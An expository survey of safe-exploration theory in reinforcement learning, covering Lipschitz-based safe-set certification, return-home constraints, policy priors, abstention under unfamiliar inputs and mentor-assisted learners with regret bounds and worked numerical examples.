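Suppose the learner stands at point 0 on a line. Every point has a safety margin, and a point with a negative margin is fatal. The learner knows that the margin at 0 is 1 and that it changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. (Such a function is called Lipschitz continuous, with constant 0.5.) The margin at distance d is therefore at least 1 − 0.5d, so every point up to distance 2 is safe. The learner walks to 2 and measures a margin of 0.4 there. The margin can't fall below zero within the next 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 units, so the learner now knows that every point up to 2.8 is safe.

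In general, the learner certifies a new state s if its safe set contains some state s′ for which

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is the lowest margin at s′ consistent with the measurements, L is the Lipschitz constant, d is the distance and h is the smallest acceptable margin, which is 0 on the line. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves by induction that this rule is safe. If every state in the current set is safe and the true margin at s′ is at least l(s′), then the true margin at s is at least h, so the enlarged set is safe too. With noisy measurements, the learner chooses its limits so that they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and it then stays safe for the whole run with at least that probability.

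The steps get shorter near the edge of the safe region. If the true margin is 1 − 0.3d, the edge is at d = 3.33. The learner certifies points up to 2, then 2.8, 3.12 and 3.25, but never reaches the edge. If its measurements may be wrong by 0.1, it gets no further than 3.

The method depends heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. A learner that assumed 0.2 when the true value was 0.3 would immediately certify every point up to 5 and could walk over the edge. Assuming too high a value is safe but can stop the learner early. If the learner can stand only on whole-numbered points, it stops at 2 when it assumes 0.5, because it can certify points only up to 2.8, and it stops at 1 when it assumes 1.

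Now suppose the margin is negative between 4 and 5 but positive again beyond 5, where the rewards are twice as high. The learner will never certify any point beyond 5, however many measurements it takes. A measurement that certified one would also certify every nearer point, including the fatal ones, which no correct measurement can do.

If the learner can only walk, it has no regret for staying where it is, because someone who knew the world could not cross the strip either. It does have regret if there is a safe crossing that it cannot work up to gradually. For example, a car approaching a gap in the road can stop in time at low speed and clear the gap at high speed, but at any speed in between it falls in. A learner that increases its speed a little at a time would have to pass through the fatal speeds. If the far side gives 1 per step and the near side 0.5, a learner that stays on the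 near side loses half of the possible reward forever. For this reason, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compares its learner only with safe policies reachable by a continuous path of safe policies from those already certified.

### A way back

An early version of the idea concerned the learner's ability to return to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that almost all exploration methods assumed the learner could recover from any mistake, which is rarely true of physical systems. A crashed helicopter cannot repair itself, and a skier can get stuck in a valley that has no lift.

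Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy δ-safe if the learner, recalled at a random moment, could get home with probability at least δ by following some fixed return policy. A policy can fail this test even if every possible world contains a way back, because the learner may not know which of two routes is the right one. In one of their grid worlds, squares have heights from 1 to 5, and the learner can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. One move to the east is 80% safe, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

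One test of the cautious method used a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. Over the same 15,000 steps, the cautious method reduced uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much as the ordinary one at a safety level of 98%, and 11 times as much at 70%, which allows a 30% chance of being unable to return. Caution helped the rover learn because a rover stuck in a crater has little left to explore.

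Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the requirement of a way back with the rule from the line. Their learner enters a new state only if it has certified that state as safe, can reach it from its current safe set and can return through certified states. It measures the most uncertain of the permitted states where a good result would enlarge the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found everything that any algorithm could certify from the same start with measurements accurate to ε.

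In a test on real terrain data from Mars, a simulated rover safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check whether it could return soon got stuck, and a version that ignored steepness drove over the rim of a crater. The rover used less cautious confidence limits than the theorem requires, so its success is only empirical evidence that those limits are safe.

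A learner that insists on a way back also rules out some harmless actions. In the two-button world, heaven has no exit, so the learner would refuse to press either button, even after a harmless test had shown which one was good.

### When the learner must also find out where actions lead

Turchetta and colleagues' learner knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe. More recent methods don't assume that the learner knows where actions lead. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, give the learner an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of states and actions that the learner can stay inside forever, whichever listed outcomes occur. The zone can include a one-way door to a place the learner knows to be safe, because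 the learner doesn't need to be able to go back.

The learner finds the largest feasible zone under its current model, explores all of it, and removes from the model every outcome that its observations and the Lipschitz constant rule out. The smaller model may allow a larger zone, so the learner repeats the process. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The process reaches what they call an equilibrium when neither changes any more, but the zone can still be smaller than the one a fully informed learner could use. They also prove that a zone cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it, so some assumption of continuity is necessary.

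Their experiments show how abruptly exploration can fail. In one task, the learner controls the speed of an object on a line, with positions and speeds restricted to whole numbers. The learner found the whole of the largest possible zone when it used the true Lipschitz constant, 1.73, or an estimate of 1.90, but only about 1% of the zone with an estimate of 2.00. Initial knowledge had a similarly large effect. The learner found the whole zone when it started with an exact model of all states within 2 units of rest, but only 0.44% when the model covered 1 unit. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration succeeds. However, the estimate must never fall below the true value, and the learner may have no safe way to tell when it has.

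Other methods begin with a policy that is safe but not very good. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, get one from a simulator or from old data, and give the learner a budget for the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the learner goes ahead when the estimate is 3 but switches to the safe policy when it is 5.

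Between runs, the learner practises in its own model of the world. A practice run ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. It therefore learns to depart from the safe policy only where it expects to do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every run and average regret goes to zero. The learner roughly doubled the initial policy's reward on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, and it kept to the budget. Because the budget limits only the expected cost, a single run can still exceed it.

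Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check each policy against a random sample of possible models instead of searching for the worst model. With enough samples, at least one sampled model is very likely to be close to the true one. Their proof can require many samples, though they report that far fewer were enough in practice. They state that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because the learner could not certify any policy as safe.

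These last three methods rely on repeated starts, but Prajapat and colleagues prove a guarantee for a single run. Their learner makes plans that return to a safe set under every plausible model and visit an informative state under at least one. It either reaches that state and learns something there, or ends up somewhere else and learns that the model predicting the visit was wrong. After a finite time, its policy is close to the best of the safe policies it can reach gradually, judged over a fixed planning horizon.

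The methods differ in what the learner must know or have at the start:

| Method | Needed at the start | Repeated starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior over possible worlds and a home state | No |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Where every action leads, the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin, and a safe set | No |
| Yang and colleagues | A set of outcomes for each action that includes the true one, an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, and a nonempty feasible zone | Yes, from any state |
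| Wendl and colleagues | Limits on how irregular the world is, and a policy that is safe under every plausible model | Yes |
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model with a known limit on its error, and the existence of a policy that is safe, with room to spare, under every plausible model | Yes |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Limits on how irregular the world is, and a safe set in which the learner can steer from place to place | No |

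### The expanding safety envelope

Most of these methods need a measure of how similar two states are. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a method, the "expanding safety envelope", that gets its information from the hypothesis class instead. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that avoid traps if that hypothesis is true. The list must include at least one action in every state that is optimal for a sufficiently patient learner. The learner then proceeds as follows:

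1. In each state, it chooses at random among the actions that are on the list of every remaining hypothesis. If there are none, the method has failed.
2. It continues until it has settled among states that it keeps revisiting, and learns how likely each of these actions is to lead to each outcome.
3. It discards every hypothesis that disagrees with what it has learned. Some actions may now be on all the remaining lists for the first time.
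4. It repeats the process until it has enough safe actions to find an optimal policy, or until a round adds no new ones.

In the two-button world with a harmless test, both lists include the test, but button A is on only one list and button B is on only the other. The learner keeps testing until it can rule out one environment, then presses the good button, which is on the remaining list. Without the test, the lists share no action, so the method fails before the first press.

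Checking whether an arbitrary class with traps is learnable is NP-hard, but Kosoy argues that a fast algorithm can determine in advance whether this method will succeed. Under any one hypothesis, the groups of states in which the learner might settle do not overlap, so the algorithm never has to track more groups than there are states.

The method does not weight worlds by their probability. If the test is fatal in any world in the class, the learner will not use it, even if that world has a prior probability of one in a million. Kosoy asks whether an algorithm could find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the method works. This is still an open question, and so is what regret bounds the method can achieve.

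### Where to be optimistic

Kosoy proposes a more selective rule than the general optimism of UCRL2. A learner should be optimistic where resolving uncertainty risks little reward and pessimistic where it risks a lot. It should try an unfamiliar lever, which can lose one unit of reward, but treat an unfamiliar button as fatal if it might be.

Whether a mistake is minor depends on the learner's lifetime, so Kosoy suggests applying the envelope method to quasi-traps as well. This might allow a regret bound that, unlike bounds based on the diameter, does not depend on the worst mistake available. She has not proved such a bound, and she acknowledges that the rule is not Bayes-optimal, though it may be a good enough approximation.

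Several of the methods above already divide the work this way. For example, Turchetta and colleagues' learner uses optimistic estimates to decide which measurements might be useful and pessimistic estimates to decide where it may go.

### Choosing whether to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) applies a similar division to a simpler problem, in which the learner can always do nothing. At each step, the learner sees an input and either commits to a routine it already has or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. For example, a surgical robot with a procedure that works well on typical patients might have to decide whether to use it on an unusual one.

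Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution, so the learner's choices do not affect them. Regret is the difference in reward between the learner and someone who knows which inputs to commit on.

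Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, which costs little when losses have a limit. Liaw and Plaut prove that a single careless trial can be ruinous when they do not. Suppose the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite and the reward for committing on input x is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is its distance. An algorithm that always commits on the first step has an expected regret of at least

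L · E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞.

The average distance can be infinite even though every input is at a finite distance. In a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, half of all inputs lie within 1 unit of the centre and only about 1 in 1,570 lies more than 1,000 units away. But multiplying the distance by ten makes inputs beyond it only about ten times as rare. With L = 1, distances from 10 to 100 add about 1.5 units to the expected loss, those from 100 to 1,000 add another 1.5, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite. Most first trials would still do little harm. The result also holds if the algorithm commits with some fixed probability, or first abstains for a fixed number of steps. It does not apply to distributions with a finite average distance.

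### When every input is unfamiliar

Their second theorem shows that cautious exploration also has limits. Suppose every input in a run of T steps is at distance T from the origin. In one world committing always gives 1, and in the other it gives 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. Both worlds satisfy all the assumptions.

Until the learner commits, it sees exactly the same thing in both worlds, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both. If it does commit, the first time loses LT − 1 units in the second world. If it never does, it misses T units in the first. Its regret, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore at least

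q · (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q) · T/2.

The average regret across the two worlds is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, and both grow linearly with T. At least one world must have regret no smaller than this average, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per step goes to zero. With L = 0.5 and T = 1,000, the regret in one of the worlds is at least 249.5 units, about a quarter of the most the learner could earn.

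The argument is much like the one for two buttons. The learner also knows that committing is good at the origin, but every input is too far from the origin for this to help.

### A trusted region that grows slowly

In a run of T steps, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on nearly all inputs farther than ln T from the origin. It divides the trusted region within that distance into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps a separate average of the rewards in each. It commits in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, then always abstains there. Unlike the learner on the line, it incurs some losses in order to learn, but the size of the trusted region limits each loss. The region's radius grows slowly with the length of the run, from about 6.9 for a thousand steps to 13.8 for a million.

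The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward that the learner may miss outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, average regret goes to zero. In the impossible case above, every input is outside the region, so the second term is T.

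Learning can be extremely slow in practice. Ignoring the logarithms, cutting the first term's share of the possible reward tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps in one dimension and a trillion times as many in ten dimensions. With the logarithms included, the first term is larger than the total possible reward until about 24 million steps, even in one dimension with L + σ² = 1 and the bound's constant factor set to 1.

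The second term also falls slowly if extreme inputs are common. With Cauchy inputs, the learner abstains on about 4.8% of inputs in a run of 500,000 steps and still abstains on 2.3% in a run of a trillion. If committing would always have earned 1, the learner loses that share of the possible reward.

Liaw and Plaut ran small one-dimensional simulations of up to 500,000 steps. They compared their cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard bandit algorithm that ignores how unfamiliar an input is. The cautious and standard algorithms both did well when committing always gave a reward of 1. They also did well when the reward was 1 − |x| and the inputs followed a normal distribution, because extreme inputs were so rare. With the same reward and Cauchy inputs, the standard algorithm suffered enormous losses, while the cautious one learned where to commit. Always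 abstaining avoided these losses but missed about 0.28 units of reward per step that the learner could have earned near the origin. Liaw and Plaut did not test any other cautious algorithm because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

The algorithm must be given L and the noise level in advance, and abstaining must always be safe. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but stopping halfway through may be worse than continuing. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the losses also differ from traps, because any single loss becomes negligible in a long enough run, and they leave traps for later work.

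## How much help from a mentor is enough?

A mentor who knows which actions are fatal can give a learner evidence that no safe measurement provides. In the two-button world without a test, the learner can ask the mentor to make the first press, and one answer is enough. A learner that asked at every step would do exactly as well as its mentor but never better, and it would take up all of the mentor's time. Theorists therefore try to limit both the learner's regret and the number of times it asks.

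### Delegating one action at a time

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner has one extra option at each step, which is to let the mentor choose the action. The mentor's action affects the world just as if the learner had taken it, and the learner sees both the action and the next state. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement in finite MDPs with traps and no resets. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

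- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value (one whose Q⁰ is below V⁰).
- With a probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient learner.

Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane. A sane mentor need not be skilled. In a bandit with five levers, no lever is fatal, so a mentor who pulls levers at random is sane for ε = 0.1. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would lose the same share of reward forever. The learner has to learn from the mentor which actions are safe, and then work out which of them are best.

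The learner starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it. It divides its life into intervals. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the mentor would sometimes take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. After every step, it updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

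In Kosoy's version of the two-button world, one of the two actions, a and b, is safe and the other is fatal. Under the first hypothesis the mentor always takes a, and under the second it always takes b. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates. If the mentor takes a, the learner can rule out the second hypothesis and take a by itself from then on. It avoids the trap by delegating once, without seeing what b does.

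The learner delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each delegation gives it, on average, at least on the order of ηε of information. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

The threshold lets the learner take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make the learner delegate again and again. But with it, the learner may drop the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then enter a trap. The longer the learner expects to run, the lower it should set η. It has to choose η and the length of the intervals in advance, so it must know roughly how long it will run.

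With suitable choices, the learner's regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below

C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions and C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify. The quantity t̄ is closely related to the bias span and measures roughly how much reward the learner can lose through a recoverable mistake. The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), much more slowly than the effective horizon, so the share of steps on which the learner delegates goes to zero.

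The guarantee takes effect only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C set to 1, Ξ is about 86. Regret below 0.1 then requires 1 − γ to be about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is an effective horizon of about 550 billion steps, or 17,500 years at one step per second. With a probability of at least 80%, the learner delegates at most about 3.3 million times over that horizon, an average of once every 170,000 steps. With only two hypotheses, a horizon of 11 million steps would be enough. In either case, cutting the regret tenfold requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. Kosoy proved no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm or a better proof might give the same guarantee over a far shorter horizon.

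### Small losses that add up

The theorem covers only finite MDPs. Vanessa Kosoy has also constructed a pair of more complicated worlds in which a sane mentor is no help. The learner has three actions, a, b and c, where c means "commit". Neither world gives any reward until the learner first takes c, at some step τ. From then until step 2τ, the first world gives a reward of 1 at each step with a probability equal to the share of a among the learner's earlier actions. The second world does the same with b. After step 2τ, neither gives any reward.

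In the first world, the best policy takes action a for a long time and then commits. Taking b once before then loses only about one unit of reward, which counts as a minor mistake. Suppose the mentor in both worlds tosses a coin to choose between a and b until it is time to commit. This mentor takes the best action half the time and never does serious damage with any single action, so it is sane under the natural extension of the definition.

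The mentor's behavior and the observations are the same in both worlds until somebody commits, so the learner must choose its earlier actions without knowing which world it is in. A learner that takes actions a and b equally often and commits at step 1,000 earns about 500 units, while one that knew which world it was in would have earned nearly 1,000. Taking action a more often would raise earnings in one world and lower them by the same amount in the other, as with the two buttons.

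A finite MDP cannot work like this, because it has too few states to keep an unlimited count. Kosoy considers also requiring the mentor to avoid small losses far in the future, but notes that this may be too demanding.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee for the class of all computable environments, where asymptotically optimal learners end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets its mentor choose, so it never explores by itself.

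Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. Each contains the truth and a finite amount of uncertainty. For every number m, Mentee calculates how much information it expects to gain from m steps of the mentor's guidance, measured by how far those steps would change its beliefs. Its probability of asking at step t is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (c/m) · G(m, k)},

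where G(m, k) is the gain that Mentee expected k steps ago from m steps of guidance, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and c is a constant that sets how readily it asks. The weights add up to 1. The terms with k above 0 keep the probability up for several steps after a promising moment, so the mentor has a chance to stay in charge for all m steps.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking goes to zero with probability 1 because, like Inq, it has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, under ordinary discounting, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor would. Once the mentor has nothing more to teach it, Mentee correctly predicts the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would notice if the mentor's were better.

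Like asymptotic optimality, this second guarantee applies from wherever Mentee ends up, so it holds even in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best. The theorems also set no limit on how long any of this takes.

Mentee was the fourth agent in the earlier grid-world experiment, the one that avoided the traps. The grid had 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of being a trap. It also had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where every trap was and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did not know the mentor's policy. It considered every policy that, on each square, picks at random from some set of permitted directions. There are 15¹⁰⁰ such policies, but Mentee could learn about each square separately.

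On average, Mentee earned more than the three asymptotically optimal agents and more than the mentor. It asked the mentor for help on about 6.7% of steps. A random walker that finds a dispenser soon wanders off, whereas Mentee could go back to it, though its approximate planning method slowed its return. The result shows that a learner can outperform a safe but unskilled mentor in a small world, but it gives no evidence about mentors who don't know where the traps are.

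### When rare questions are not enough

In a finite MDP, a learner can ask about every state, given enough time. Maillard and colleagues (2019) also assumed finitely many states. Their learner asks for sample runs from its current position, and their regret bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues (2024), both this learner's regret and the number of sample runs can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the length of the learner's own run.

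Plaut and colleagues wanted a result for a learner that never meets the same situation twice. At each step, the learner sees its situation described as a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. As before, the payoff for an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of its payoffs. Each probability is conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet, so the product is the chance of getting through the whole run without one, even if the dangers at different steps are connected.

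Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the learner's. Total regret has to go to zero, not just regret per step. The learner never observes a payoff, because avoiding an accident doesn't reveal how likely it was, so everything it knows about danger comes from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer more than once, the learner needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If μ(x, a) is the payoff for action a on input x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any two inputs x and x′,

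|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. A doctor who knows how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two cases would not be similar, and the description of the situation would have to place them further apart.

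Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough if the learner asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps. Its worst-case regret then approaches 1 as the run gets longer, which means that in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges and slightly risky in the middle. The fully safe action varies from section to section without a pattern, so the learner can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

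Suppose a run has a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 times. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The learner has no answer for at least 9,000 of the sections, where it can only guess. It takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of surviving the run is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Dividing the inputs into a million sections would make the problem easier, because each mistake would carry so little risk that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. The problem is hard when there are many more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps.

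### A mentor the learner can predict

The mentor in that proof follows a policy with no pattern. The result reverses when the mentor's policy comes from a class that the learner could learn if nothing were fatal. For example, the mentor might be a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The learner doesn't know the distance, but from each answer it can infer what the driver would do in a range of other cases.

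A class is simple enough if it meets either of two conditions. The first is a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. This condition also requires "smooth" inputs, meaning that they don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Otherwise an opponent could keep choosing distances in whatever narrow gap the learner had not yet settled. The second condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement on the class but allows any inputs. It means that a learner told the right answer after every guess can keep its mistakes below a fixed number, whatever inputs an opponent chooses.

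The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in the class (or in a finite set that approximates the class). It asks the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights. But before acting, it finds the nearest input for which the mentor gave the answer it is about to use. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor again.

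Suppose all distances between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the learner has seen the driver brake at 0.30 but not at 0.31. The first part of the algorithm keeps mistakes rare, because a learner that uses both answers can be wrong only between 0.30 and 0.31, which is 1% of inputs. The second part limits the harm from each mistake, because the learner copies an answer that the driver gave less than 0.01 away, which adds at most 0.01L to the risk.

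Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In a run of a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, these rates give a regret of 1%, with questions on 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, the regret is 52% and the learner asks on 72% of steps. The algorithm requires the class of policies, the length of the run and the distance between any two inputs, but not the value of L. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

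### From survival to reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether a learner could also earn high reward in a single run of an MDP with irreversible actions, while asking for help less and less often. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, even with infinitely many states. Their proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. A run of 10,000 steps with one-dimensional states and L = 1 shows how the reductions fit together, ignoring constants and logarithms.

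The starting point is an ordinary learner that hears the mentor's answer after every guess and makes very few mistakes, say one in 10,000 steps. The first reduction limits it to asking on 1,000 of those steps, chosen at random. It now learns a tenth as often, so it may make about ten mistakes instead of one.

In the second reduction, the learner also asks whenever the nearest state with a matching answer is more than 0.01 away. This takes about 100 more questions. Each of the ten mistakes can now change the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.01, so all ten together can change them by at most 0.1.

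The third reduction leaves the algorithm as it is and shows that its reward must be close to the mentor's. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so regret has two sources: the learner may reach worse states, and it may act worse in the states it reaches. Earlier steps bound the second source. To bound the first, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that the learner never sees payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that represent the chance of moving into any given group of states. At every step, the learner's probability of being in any group of states is therefore within 0.1 of the mentor's. Since the reward per step is at most 1, the learner loses at most about 0.1 per step, or 1,000 units in the whole run.

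For states with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again up to constants and logarithms. An average regret of 0.1 therefore takes 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 for n = 1, a million for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. At one step per second, 10²² steps would take over 300 trillion years, and the learner would still be asking on a tenth of them. The number of dimensions matters so much because the learner has to collect answers from all over the space before most states look familiar.

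Traps do not seem to cause this slowness. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for a learner without a mentor, in worlds where it can recover from every mistake.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The finite set of policies that approximates the class takes a lot of computation to construct, and the learner has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Their learner starts with no data, and they suggest that providing earlier data could greatly reduce the number of questions to the mentor.

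### How the assumptions compare

In all four results, the share of steps on which the learner asks for help goes to zero. They differ in what they assume and in the standard they apply:

| Result | Worlds covered | Condition on the mentor | What the learner needs at the start | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite MDPs with traps | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes an optimal action, in every state | A finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor, one of them true | Regret against the best policy goes to zero |
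| Cohen and colleagues | All computable environments | None for the theorems, but exploration is only as safe as the mentor | Priors over worlds and mentor policies that include the true ones | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the learner's position |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A sequence of inputs, any of which may be dangerous | Fixed policy from a simple class, with local generalization | The class of policies and a measure of distance | Chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
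| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | MDPs with traps and infinitely many states | The same | The same | Average reward approaches the mentor's from the same start |

Only Kosoy's learner is guaranteed to approach the best possible reward over its whole life, but it has the strictest requirements for its mentor and needs the most explicit knowledge. Plaut and colleagues' learners can manage with a mediocre mentor, but they aren't guaranteed to outperform it.

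### If the mentor makes mistakes

Kosoy's first condition allows no fatal errors. Human experts make them, and over a long run even a careful mentor has many chances to make one. If a mentor has a one in a million chance of a fatal slip on each delegated action, the chance of at least one over the 3.3 million delegations in the example above is 96%.

A mentor's mistake can cause harm later even if the learner survives it at first. If the mentor once takes an action with a 1% chance of disaster and nothing happens, Kosoy's learner may conclude that the action is safe. It could then repeat the action until the disaster happens.

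*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the theory, was less strict about the mentor's safety. In it, the learner cannot see its rewards and has to infer them from the mentor's behaviour. The mentor may be a "soft maximizer", which takes worse actions with exponentially lower probability. Such a mentor can fall into a trap, as long as the probability of this goes to zero as the horizon grows, but the optimal action has to be the mentor's most likely one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped that last requirement by letting the learner see its rewards, and Kosoy's theorem builds on this weaker condition. Kosoy has said that she worked out the details only for mentors who never take unsafe actions.

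Plaut and colleagues say their theorem still holds when the mentor is unsafe, but is less useful. If the mentor would get through the run 90% of the time, the learner's chance of doing so approaches at least 90%. If the mentor is almost certain to fail, the learner can fail too and still have no regret. In their 2024 paper, they therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

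### If the mentor is too slow

A learner that may delegate at any step needs a mentor who is ready at every step. That is reasonable to expect of a surgeon watching over an operation, but not of a person supervising a machine that makes a thousand decisions a second.

The learner could instead hand over control for a block of steps and treat the block as one action. Kosoy points out that this adds an exponential penalty to the regret bound. If the mentor takes the best action with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance of 20 best actions in a row is 10⁻²⁰. The lifetime the bound requires is proportional to 1/ε, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ would make it about 10¹⁹ times longer. She considers finding a better way to share control an open problem.

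Handing over control can also affect what happens next. The theorem assumes that an action has the same results whether the agent or the mentor takes it, but a human mentor will at least remember having acted, and may behave differently afterwards.

### If the learner goes beyond what the mentor understands

A mentor can have a good record without being able to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues compare their method with others in which the mentor watches the learner and blocks risky actions. They consider blocking better if the mentor can spot such actions as they arise. But in a complex world, a mentor may have avoided some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to anyone. Such a mentor is safe when acting alone but might not stop the learner from trying one of these sequences.

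The researcher Jessica Taylor raised a related objection in a discussion with Kosoy. A mentor who acts sensibly alone may not know what to do in a situation the learner has created. Her example was a learner halfway through building a nuclear reactor, with a mentor who doesn't understand how reactors work. Even a learner that imitated the mentor perfectly could cause this problem, because people keep much of their reasoning in their heads, and a mentor who takes over sees the learner's half-finished work but not the reasoning behind it.

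Kosoy replied that the mentor could keep a "diary" that records the reasons for each action as completely as possible. The diary would count as part of the environment. Since the learner does only what the mentor might have done, it would have to keep the diary too, and the mentor could read it before taking over. If the mentor would never build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, it would teach the learner not to build one without first writing such an explanation.

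Taylor answered that this was essentially the same as making the learner's reasoning transparent. Kosoy agreed, but thought it an advantage that the transparency would come from the learning process itself, without a separate technique.

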